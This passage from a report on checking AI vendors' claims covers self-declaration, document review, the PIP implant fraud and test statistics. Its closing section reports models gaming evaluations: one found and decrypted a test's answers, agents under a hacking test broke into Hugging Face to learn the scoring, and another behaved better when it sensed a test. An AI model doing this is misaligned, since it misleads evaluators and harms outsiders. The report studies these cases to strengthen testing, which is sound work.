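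Assessors were in short supply. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits them, counted about 2,000 companies certified since early 2025. At that pace, certifying 40,000 companies would take about thirty years, but the pace was rising and the Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028.

The 110 requirements still apply, but the department must remove the outside assessments from existing contracts, according to Troutman's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). More than 1,100 companies and others answered a request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms.

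The Department of War has thus gone back to relying on declarations, but with stricter requirements than in 2016. A level 2 contractor must now record its assessment result in a government database, close any permitted gaps within 180 days and affirm its compliance every year. If it doesn't affirm, its assessment lapses. The department may also carry out some assessments itself.

These inspections have been rare. DIBCAC carried out 220 of them, or about 73 a year. If it chose at random among 80,000 companies, each would be inspected about once every 1,100 years on average.

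The other threat is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors who knowingly make false claims and gives whistleblowers a share. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score*, an unsigned case summary, describes a contractor that left a positive score on file while the score in its own records was −142, and corrected it three months after a subpoena. The contractor settled for $4.6 million, one of seven cybersecurity settlements under the Act in 2025. Even if all seven had been that large and had involved defence contractors, the total would average about $400 for each of the 80,000 companies, far less than a security programme costs.

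Contractors seem more worried than these odds suggest. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, surveyed 302 of them in 2026, and 84% said they feared liability under the Act for an inaccurate score, MeriTalk reported. The average self-assessed score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year, still less than half of the 110 that the contracts require. The share of contractors with high confidence in their scores fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Asking for a number seems to have helped, because a company can honestly report a 51, while a yes-or-no declaration would make it choose between lying and losing the contract. But among the companies with the weakest compliance, 80% were still confident that a review would confirm their score.

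### Speed, cost and inside knowledge

Supporters of self-declaration argue first that it is fast. CLASP agrees, but only when the product is sold in a single market. A maker that sells in several countries may get its product on sale sooner with one certificate from an accredited body, because authorities in different countries can agree to accept each other's certificates.

The department suspended CMMC on grounds of cost. Michael Duffey, its head of acquisition, described cybersecurity regulation as a barrier that locked out start-ups and small manufacturers. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses' compliance costs. But compliance includes the security itself, which their contracts already required. The suspension therefore saves the most money for companies that weren't complying, since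 a company that already met the requirements saves only the assessor's fee and the cost of preparing for the visit.

The Cyber AB says that about 80% of its assessors are small businesses that have had to meet the same 110 requirements. This shows that small companies can meet them, but these companies are security specialists that chose to enter the business, and the Cyber AB admits that some candidates failed. Self-declaration can also hurt small firms. A speaker on a panel covered by PubKGroup said it puts companies that spend money on security at a disadvantage against those that only claim to.

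The maker knows its product best, which is an argument for self-declaration, but that knowledge may never reach the person who signs the declaration. The Cyber AB, which also had to meet the 110 requirements, found that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It explained that IT staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own failure. This account supports outside assessment, in which the Cyber AB has an obvious interest, but the problem it describes is plausible in any company where the people who built the product also assess it.

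Outside assessments have a weakness too. They describe a company at one point in time, a problem that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, raised in September 2026. A maker can update its declaration whenever its product changes, which could be an advantage for AI systems if the declaration requires these updates.

### What an AI declaration should contain

The EU's AI Act requires a declaration that identifies the system, the provider and the signatory, and states that the system complies with the Act. The declaration doesn't have to include performance figures. Accuracy and known risks belong in the instructions for use. A buyer who wants to hold a vendor to a performance claim therefore needs a fuller declaration, written into the contract.

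The American rule on cybersecurity scores is a useful model. It requires a contractor to report the date of the assessment, the total score, a short description of the system and the date by which it will reach a score of 110 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The table below gives similar information for the referral-letter software from the previous section, with invented figures.

| Item | Example |
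|---|---|
| Exact claim | The software misses fewer than 1 in 100 urgent letters and flags at most 10 in 100 others. |
| System version | Release 4.2, the name and version of the language model it runs on, and the urgency threshold. |
| Test conditions | 1,200 urgent and 8,000 other letters from two hospitals, none used in development. It missed 5 urgent letters and flagged 640 others. |
| Known failures | Of the 5 missed letters, 4 were among the 60 handwritten ones. The vendor has not tested referrals for children. |
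| Named signatory | A director who has seen the full results, and a company that the buyer can sue in its own country. |
| Duty to update | A new test and declaration before any change to the model or threshold. The declaration lapses after twelve months. |

Five misses in 1,200 letters is about 0.4%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is just under 1%, so the test supports the claim. But the software missed 7% of the handwritten letters. A clinic where half of the urgent letters are handwritten should expect it to miss more than 3 in 100, and would learn this only from the entry on known failures. The entry also makes the declaration easier to enforce, because if the vendor's records show a failure that the declaration leaves out, the buyer has evidence that the vendor knew about it.

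The director should see the raw results rather than a summary from the development team, for the reason the Cyber AB gave. A signature from a subsidiary with no assets gives the buyer little protection, so the buyer may also want a guarantee from the parent company or proof of insurance.

The duty to update is the hardest part for a vendor to keep, because many vendors build on another company's language model. These vendors can't honestly sign unless their supplier promises to keep the version fixed or give notice of changes. If a vendor forgets to update its declaration or goes out of business, the automatic lapse, borrowed from CMMC, means the buyer only has to prove that no current declaration exists, not that anything changed.

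## Review of the maker's documents

A vendor can sign an honest declaration based on a badly designed test, and a buyer who reads only the declaration won't notice the flaw. A document reviewer examines the evidence behind the declaration but doesn't run the product. A thorough review covers more than the documents the maker chose to send.

### How a review works

The reviewer first checks that the file contains every document the law, standard or contract requires for the version on sale. She then lists the maker's claims and looks for the evidence behind each. Some claims may have none, and others may rest on evidence for a slightly different claim, such as a test of last year's model. She also examines the test methods, including how the maker chose the sample, who ran the test and when the pass mark was set.

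Next she audits the quality system, the procedures by which a maker controls design, production, changes and complaints. She picks a few recent complaints or changes and traces each through the records to see whether staff followed the procedures. She also interviews staff, preferably without their managers present.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, turned these steps into a kit for AI. The kit has a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone from executives to the people a system affects, a rubric of good practice and a template for the final report. The team tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-assistance tool at a government agency, and interviewed six experts. They found it usable and effective at identifying problems specific to each system. But they applied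 their own method to only two systems, so the trial can't show how many problems the kit missed.

At the end, the reviewer approves the file, rejects it, or approves it on conditions, such as requiring the maker to supply a missing test by a certain date. Somebody then has to check that the maker has met the conditions. In 2001, French inspectors accepted a breast-implant maker's corrections and wrote that they would verify them at the next inspection. That inspection took place more than eight years later, according to *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2012), a report by France's health products agency (Afssaps) and health ministry.

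### Reading an accuracy table

Suppose a vendor sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs and gives a clinic this table. The vendor and the numbers are invented.

| Photographs | Number tested | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious moles | 400 | 376 (94%) |
| Harmless moles | 1,600 | 1,472 (92%) |

The clinic's reviewer asks where the test photographs came from. Half of the suspicious moles came from a hospital that had also supplied photographs for training. The software caught 198 of those 200 but only 178 of the 200 from elsewhere, so a new customer should expect a rate closer to 89%. The reviewer also checks how common suspicious moles were in the test, where they made up one in five. If they make up one in a hundred at the clinic, 10,000 photographs will include 100 suspicious moles. At the advertised rate of 94%, the software will flag 94 of them, along with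 792 harmless ones, so only about one flag in nine will be right.

She then asks what the vendor left out. The vendor's log lists 2,300 photographs, but staff had removed 300 as too dark or blurred, including 60 of suspicious moles. If those 60 were counted, the detection rate would be between 82%, if the software missed them all, and 95%, if it caught them all.

The software gives each photograph a score and flags those above a threshold. The table uses a threshold of 0.3, which an engineer picked after comparing several settings on these same photographs. The product ships with a threshold of 0.5. At that setting, the vendor's score file shows 340 detections out of 400, or 85%.

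Finally, she asks which version the vendor tested. It tested 2.1 but now sells 2.3, which uses a new image model. She approves the file on condition that, before the clinic uses 2.3, the vendor tests it at the shipped threshold on a set of photographs that includes blurred ones and excludes any from hospitals that supplied training data.

### Why a certified company can sell a poor product

The clinic's reviewer was examining a product file, which covers one product's design and tests, whereas a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard for AI. To be certified, a company needs, among other things, an AI policy, people with defined responsibilities, and procedures for assessing risks, dealing with problems and auditing itself. A certifier reads the procedures, interviews staff and samples the records.

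The standard sets no minimum accuracy for any product. A company could follow its procedures perfectly, find that its software misses 30% of suspicious moles, record the risk and decide to sell it anyway. Its certificate could still be valid, so a buyer can't infer from the certificate how well the software performs. Good procedures do make the company more likely to notice and fix faults.

Kim and colleagues argue that assessors should examine both the process and the results, because each gives useful but incomplete evidence. European law required both kinds of check for breast implants in the 2000s, and a large fraud still got past them.

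### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in southern France, sold silicone breast implants around the world. From 2003, EU law put such implants in the highest risk class, so a notified body had to review the design file as well as audit the quality system. The maker also had to declare any change to the product in advance, including a change of raw material. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) summarised TÜV's task as assessing the quality system for design, manufacture and final inspection, and examining the design file.

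PIP submitted its breast implant design in February 2004 and TÜV Rheinland certified it 19 days later, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. TÜV Rheinland acknowledges in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that it never tested the implants.

The design file specified a medical gel from NuSil, an American supplier. Criminal investigators established that PIP had been using another gel since October 2002. This gel was at least 90% an industrial silicone oil, with a small amount of a compound sold to protect electronic components. PIP had no written procedure for making it, and its quality varied from batch to batch. The company used industrial gel in 75% of its implants and saved millions of euros, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

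PIP knew when the auditors were coming. Richards reported in *Breast Implants Arrest Made* that its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling employees to hide the gel from inspectors. Medical Xpress (2013) quoted a lawyer for TÜV, who said that trucks took the gel away, computers were cleared of every reference to it, and every employee lied.

TÜV's auditors visited PIP six times between November 2003 and January 2010 and found its quality system compliant each time. They were checking whether PIP followed its procedures, and PIP showed them complete paperwork describing implants filled with the right gel. Australia's government regulator, the TGA, did no better with the same method when it audited PIP's quality system in 2003, in an announced visit. TÜV said in later litigation that the faults the TGA recorded included holes in a floor and doors that opened at the same time.

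The fraud came to light because surgeons reported ruptured implants and an informant supplied photographs of containers of the wrong material. Inspectors from the French agency arrived in March 2010, seven weeks after TÜV's last audit. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) describes how the inspectors found six discarded containers of industrial silicone despite having given five days' notice. Unlike TÜV's auditors, they wanted to know why implants were rupturing, and one had received a photograph of such containers the day before the inspection.

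The inspectors chose and sealed their own samples, and laboratories confirmed that PIP had used a different gel from NuSil's. But the implants passed the standard's fatigue test, so a laboratory that ran only that test would have missed the fraud.

Estimates of how many women received PIP implants range from 125,000 (The Independent, *Breast implants court case*) to more than 400,000 (Medical Xpress, *German firm on trial over faulty French breast implants*, 2013), with Medical Xpress (2013) giving 300,000 in 65 countries. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that PIP sold nearly a million implants with the defective gel, which best fits the highest estimate if most women received two. About 30,000 of the women were French, and more than 18,000 of them had implants removed. The gel could irritate tissue and the implants tended to rupture early, but French experts found no evidence of a higher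 cancer risk than with other brands.

### The gel that PIP didn't buy

PIP deleted its purchases of industrial gel from the database but didn't invent purchases of NuSil gel to replace them. In 2004 it bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 implants that should have contained roughly 300 grams each, or about six tonnes in total. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November of that year.

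TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds because PIP bought many materials, including seven other NuSil gels, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to separate them all and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. That is a fair description of the work, but an implant is mostly gel, and the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence pointed out that TÜV could simply have asked NuSil how much it had delivered.

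TÜV also argued that its auditors didn't need the design file, because auditing a quality system is a separate job from reviewing that file. The French courts rejected this argument. If the auditors don't have the file, one reviewer knows which gel the maker should use and another sees which gel it buys, but nobody compares the two.

Afssaps doubted that even an unannounced inspection would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud. The French courts thought it would have, because employees hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The courts' argument is stronger, since a factory can't fill thousands of implants without keeping gel on site. The agency also had its own record to defend, because it had not inspected PIP between 2001 and 2010.

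### What the courts expected of the certifier

PIP went into liquidation in 2010, and many women and distributors sued TÜV. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the maker's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left liability to national law.

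French courts found such evidence in the purchase records and in repeated faults in sterilisation and complaint handling. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation upheld findings that TÜV should have made an unannounced visit by September 2006 and that auditors from its French sister company had played down the faults they found.

In a separate case in 2021, the court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff, in a ruling covering more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Cour de cassation later confirmed that TÜV had breached its duty but overturned the compensation, because the lower court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. Courts elsewhere mostly sided with TÜV. By TÜV Rheinland's count, German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also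 rejected them.

The European court's rule gives certifiers little reason to examine records closely. They must investigate further only when there are warning signs, and a certifier that examines few records will see few of those signs.

The EU has since made some of the deeper checks routine. In September 2013, the European Commission set out rules under which inspection bodies would make random, unannounced factory audits and check for substituted raw materials, Medical Xpress reported. As adopted in 2017, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to visit unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices. For devices in the highest risk class, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities bought with the number of devices made. This comparison may be more valuable than the unannounced visits because it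 is part of regular surveillance, while a fraud could continue for years between visits.

### Why false evidence gets through

A reviewer can find gaps, contradictions and poor methods by reading the maker's documents, but not careful forgery, because a careful forger makes all the documents agree. The reviewer can detect it only by comparing the documents with records that the forger doesn't control or didn't think to change, such as a supplier's delivery records.

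Selective reporting is even harder to spot, because every document in the file is genuine. A system that is right 90% of the time has about a 9% chance of scoring 93% or more on a 200-item test. If the vendor runs five such tests, each on new items, and files only the best result, the chance rises to about 39%. To catch this, the reviewer needs a log of every run, kept where the testing team can't edit it.

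Interviews may not help if the whole staff is hiding something. But an informant revealed PIP's secret, so a reviewer should also offer staff a confidential way to get in touch.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At each higher level, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out significant deception. The authors place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two unachievable for now. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from demand for deeper audits. Their admission that auditors can't yet rule out deception is more credible because it does little to promote audits.

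### Documents about AI systems

| Document | What it is | What a reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | The developer's summary of a model's uses, test results and limits. A system card usually also covers safeguards. | Full results, including tests that the developer left out |
| Vendor questionnaire | The vendor's answers to a buyer's questions | A document behind each important answer |
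| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certifier's confirmation that an organisation's management of AI meets the standard | The scope of the certificate and the audit report |
| Safety case | A structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The assumptions, and any evidence against the conclusion |

Cards and questionnaires are the maker's own statements, so someone who only reads them hasn't yet reviewed any evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Buyers can improve a questionnaire by asking for things they can check. Most vendors can answer yes to "Do you test for bias?", but "Attach your latest results by age group" gives the reviewer results to examine.

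A safety case gives the reviewer more to check, because its author has to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose the mole software misses 11% of suspicious moles, and a nurse, who misses 20%, looks at every photograph it doesn't flag. In its safety case, the vendor multiplies the two rates and concludes that only 2.2% will get past both. That is right only if the nurse is no more likely to miss the moles that the software missed. If both tend to miss the same faint moles, up to 11% could get through. The reviewer can find this flaw without doubting either measurement.

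Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a completed safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that those involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

All of these documents go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that they expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

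### When review works better than testing

No test of the mole software could establish whether patients agreed to the use of their photographs. A reviewer would need the consent forms, the licences and a list of the training data. With this list, she could also check whether any test photographs had been used in training. A tester can sometimes get a model to reproduce material from its training data, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the material wasn't there.

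Documents can also help check claims about who made a system. An invoice would have settled who made the robot dog in New Delhi. A developer that trained its own model should have logs, computing bills and intermediate versions of the model from throughout training, and forging a consistent set would take a lot of work. Reviewers in South Korea examined training logs when a company's claim to have built its own model came into doubt.

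Records and interviews are also the main way to learn about a company's internal processes, such as who can change a model, who can stop a release and what happened after the last ten complaints. The same applies to AI systems that a company uses only internally, which outsiders usually can't test.

Review can also help with failures too rare to show up in a test. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure. A reviewer can instead check whether the design has a second safeguard and whether the same problem would defeat both.

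## Independent testing

The vendor of the invented referral-letter software says it misses fewer than 1 in 100 urgent letters and flags at most 10 in 100 non-urgent ones. A reviewer can confirm that the vendor's records support these figures, but they are based on letters from two other hospitals. To find out how the software would handle its own letters, a hospital has to run it on them or hire someone to do so.

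### Testing the letter software

The tester first writes a plan that states the exact claim, the version and settings, the number of letters and the pass mark. He gives a dated copy to someone outside the test before any results exist, so that neither he nor the hospital can later drop letters with inconvenient results.

He then gets the software through an ordinary customer account and tests the version the hospital will use, which isn't always the newest. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers version 5.5 of the Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database. Cognitec was already on version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A marketing manager at the company said upgrades had made the software more accurate and much less biased,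 but the police didn't have those upgrades.

The letters should come from the hospital's own recent post, because software can perform much worse in a new setting. Hospitals found this with a widely used model for predicting sepsis. Letters written after the vendor last trained the software are best, because they can't have been in its training data.

Two doctors label each letter as urgent or routine without seeing the software's answer, and a third settles disagreements. The doctors' mistakes limit what the test can measure. If 1 in 100 of the letters they label urgent is really routine, a perfect system will seem to miss 1% of urgent letters.

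The tester runs all the letters at fixed settings, without the vendor's staff involved. An urgent letter that crashes the software counts as a miss. The vendor may keep copies of any letters run on its servers, so the tester can't treat those letters as unseen in the next test.

His report gives separate results for the groups that matter to the hospital, such as handwritten letters and referrals of children, each with a range of uncertainty. Like the vendor's declaration, his result expires after a year or when the model or threshold changes. It also expires if a new clinic changes the mix of letters. He sets aside some labelled letters for the retest.

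### How many trials a claim needs

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system that fails in a share p of cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing every trial, and the bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who sees no misses in 300 urgent letters can therefore say with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1 in 100.

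The minimum test, with 300 urgent letters, is harsh because software fails if it misses even one. Software that misses only 0.4% of urgent letters, well within the claim, would fail about 70% of the time. A larger test can allow a few misses. In every row of this table, software that misses 1% or more of urgent letters has less than a 5% chance of passing.

| Urgent letters tested | Misses allowed | Chance that software with a 0.4% miss rate passes |
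|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 94% |

The fairer test takes more work. If one letter in ten is urgent, the doctors have to label about 20,000 letters to find 2,000 urgent ones. The tester also can't start with 300 and keep adding letters until the software passes, because that gives bad software extra chances.

Exposing a large exaggeration takes far less work. One company advertised its AI text detector as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC, it was right 53% of the time. Testing it on 20 texts would have been enough to expose the exaggeration. If passing requires at least 17 correct answers, a detector that is right 98% of the time passes more than 999 times in 1,000, while one that is right 53% of the time passes about 3 times in 1,000.

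Telling a 98% accurate system from a 99% accurate one is much harder. On 100 texts, they would make two errors and one error on average, and luck can easily reverse that order. A tester needs about 1,600 texts to have only a 5% chance of passing a 98% system as a 99% one and a 5% chance of failing a true 99% system. A one-point lead over a rival on a few hundred items is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's system is better.

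This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who weren't in its test database, and at a strict setting the software made no false matches. By the 3/n rule, the true rate is below 0.08%. But the photos show only 401 people. If the software treats all photos of one person alike, the test amounts to 401 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 0.75%.

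Small subgroups leave even more room for doubt. If the software catches all 60 handwritten urgent letters in a test, it could still miss 5% of all such letters. Comparing many groups, on the other hand, can turn up differences that aren't real. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look real by luck. The tester should therefore name the most important groups in the test plan.

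### NIST's face recognition evaluation

Few hospitals can label 20,000 letters for every product they consider. A public body can spread the cost by running one large test for everybody, as NIST has done with face recognition. Developers can enter at any time of year, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), which the institute keeps up to date. One track covers verification, in which software compares two photos, as at a passport gate. Another covers identification, in which software searches a large collection for one face.

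NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes how developers enter a free test of face recognition software on video. A developer signs an agreement, fits its software to NIST's published interface, runs a validation package and sends NIST an encrypted copy of the software. The software is compiled, so NIST can run it without seeing the source code. NIST first checks that the software gives the same output on NIST's computers as on the developer's.

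Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, explain how NIST protects the test. NIST provides no training images, and the software may not adapt to the photos it processes or contact any server. If NIST catches a program trying to make a connection, it stops all tests for that developer and deletes the developer's reports.

Developers can submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the test. They can learn something about a test from each score, even if its contents are secret. Suppose a developer enters 100 variants, each with a true accuracy of 90%, in a test with 1,000 items. If their errors are unrelated, luck alone will lift the best score to about 92.4%, compared with about 90.8% if the developer enters only three. NIST's test sets are far larger, so luck matters less,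 but a developer could still learn which changes improve results on the hidden photos.

NIST publishes every result under the developer's name. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* lets a developer withdraw without a record only until NIST receives its software. This stops developers from entering several versions and reporting only the best. The published results include error rates overall, by population group and by type of photo, as well as speed and memory use.

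More than 350 algorithms were in the verification track in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The algorithm ranked 112th on border-crossing photos failed to match two photos of the same person in 1.08% of cases, at a setting that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. So even middling software now does well on these photos.

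Vendors quote the results selectively. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in most identification scenarios, including a search among 12 million identities. It also reported that its errors in visa and border searches had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it gave no error rates. A fall of 40% could be from 1% to 0.6% or from 10% to 6%. The company added that its fairness result let customers feel confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations, but NIST doesn't test compliance with regulations.

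### What a good rank can't tell a buyer

NIST doesn't require the software it evaluates to be on sale, so a buyer has to ask whether the product on offer is the same software that was ranked, and get the answer in the contract.

The photos used in testing may also differ from those a system handles in use. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, point out that the best systems now score as high as 99.95% on standard tests, while photos from street cameras are affected by rain, masks, blur and faces turned away. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* warns that accuracy falls sharply when photo conditions are poor, and that any accuracy figure needs a description of how the photos were taken.

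Canmetin and colleagues also cite trials by London's Metropolitan Police in which reviewers could confirm only 8 of 42 matches. This is weaker evidence than it seems because when targets are rare, most alarms are false, as with the mole software. If 10 of 10,000 passers-by are on a watchlist, software that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 19 alarms, 10 of them false. The low share of correct matches might come from poor photos or from the size of the crowd.

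Error rates also depend on who is in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes a test with 858,098 search photos and a database of about 350,000 people born in four regions of the world. For one example algorithm, searches for East Asian women who weren't in the database produced about 200 times as many false matches as searches for Eastern European women. But the database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so the software had over three times as many chances to confuse East Asian women with each other. If false matches rise in proportion, the difference in numbers explains a factor of about 3.4 and still leaves a gap of about 60-fold. NIST warns that these rates don't carry over to other databases, though they allow a fair comparison of algorithms on this one.

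The British test came closer to actual use because it covered the version the police run. They make about 25,000 searches a month among some 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). For the test, the National Physical Laboratory reused a 2022 set of photos of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, and placed one picture of each person among about 180,000 custody photos. When it searched with the other pictures, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

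That result came from searches with no similarity threshold, so the software always returned its best guesses, even when the person wasn't in the database. A threshold of 0.9 eliminated the false matches but lowered the hit rate to 91.9%. At 0.8, the false match rate differed between groups in ways a single average would have hidden. In searches for people who weren't in the database, the software returned a false match 0.04% of the time for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

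The Home Office reported a hit rate of over 99% at the setting the police use, and a higher chance of false matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Its summary doesn't name the setting, so a reader can't tell which false-match rate applies. The choice of setting was contentious. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had pressed to keep a system known to be biased because a more accurate version gave them fewer suspects. A tester should therefore report results across the range of settings a user might choose. The laboratory did this in its test of a live system, summarised in the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*.

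Even this test differed greatly from police use. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database. A false-match rate of 0.01% would probably have gone unnoticed in 3,914 searches, but it could rise to about 1% in the real database if each extra photo adds the same small chance of a mistake. The volunteers' photos were also generally good, while police often have only a frame from a security camera. Officers review every match and must look for other evidence before acting, so a false match doesn't lead directly to an arrest, but the laboratory didn't test how often those reviews catch mistakes.

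The Home Office has since bought a replacement that, according to an independent test, can run at settings with no significant differences between groups.

### Sealed tests for other kinds of AI

NIST is trying to offer sealed tests for many more tasks. In July 2026 it launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which brings together organisations with unpublished data and developers who want to test their models. The data owner supplies a dataset and a task. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

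*AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* (NIST, 2026) describes a testing programme whose first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, using models that process both pictures and text. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of datasets and tasks. Most buyers can't use it yet because it started with only three tests and results from one model, and the first phase will add very few more.

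The arrangement could suit a hospital that has letters but no testing staff. If NIST accepted its dataset, the hospital would learn how leading models sort its letters without having to build a test. It would still have to test the finished product, because a vendor adds instructions and a threshold to the model. A buyer whose data isn't in the programme learns less, since NIST's *FAQs* say that models may not perform similarly on new tasks. Taking part is also voluntary, so a vendor who expects a poor score can stay away.

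### How makers and models defeat tests

A maker can program a product to recognise a test whose conditions never change. In American emissions tests, a car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the diesel cars' emissions controls in full. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

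Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015 and put the number of affected cars at about 11 million worldwide. The official laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, but the cars ran that cleanly only on the test rollers. Since 2017 the EU has required road tests for new types of car.

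AI developers can make a test unreliable without meaning to. Language models learn from text on the internet, which includes many published tests and their answers. If a model can solve 70% of the problems in a test without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a random 30% of the test, it will score about 79%. Testers can check for this by writing new problems of the same difficulty. If the score drops sharply, the model was probably trained on the old ones.

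Developers can also submit a special version for testing. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its model Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, as it disclosed in the small print. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd. If a model is downloadable, a tester can rule out such a substitution by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested file with that of the public one. If it runs on the developer's servers, the tester can use an ordinary account under a name the developer doesn't know.

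None of this helps if the product can tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, but language models can do this without special programming. A test scenario may be too tidy, or resemble published tests that the model saw in training. In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal verdict on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because an early version so often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. In March, Anthropic reported that on two questions in a web-search test, the same model had worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

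A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

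A tester can keep the test answers and scoring software on a system the model can't reach, and block internet access unless the task needs it. If it does, the tester can log every page the model opens and throw out any answer that came from a copy of the test.

To check whether the software performs differently when it recognises a test, a hospital could mix letters whose urgency is already known into its ordinary post over several weeks and compare the results with the formal test. If the software missed 4 of 1,000 urgent letters in the formal test and 20 of 1,000 in the hidden one, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. Staff would have to read the real letters as usual during the trial, so that no patient depended on untested software.

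Testers can't use a hidden trial to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon. They can instead make artificial scenarios more realistic, or run the same scenario with and without signs of a test. If they have access to the model's internal workings, they can also try to suppress the signals that go with recognising a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw somewhat more misbehaviour, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better behaved than it was. This method works only if researchers have found the right signals, and outside testers rarely have the access it requires.

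Testers can publish how they choose and score test items, so that others can criticise the method, and still keep the items themselves secret. Some people would keep the whole test secret, since a cheat could learn from a published test what to evade. Taylor, who helped set up NIST's centre for testing AI and now runs an AI company, replies that cryptographers settled this question long ago by publishing their algorithms. The comparison holds only in part, because cryptographers still keep the key secret, and the test items are the equivalent of the key.

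### Claims that anyone can check

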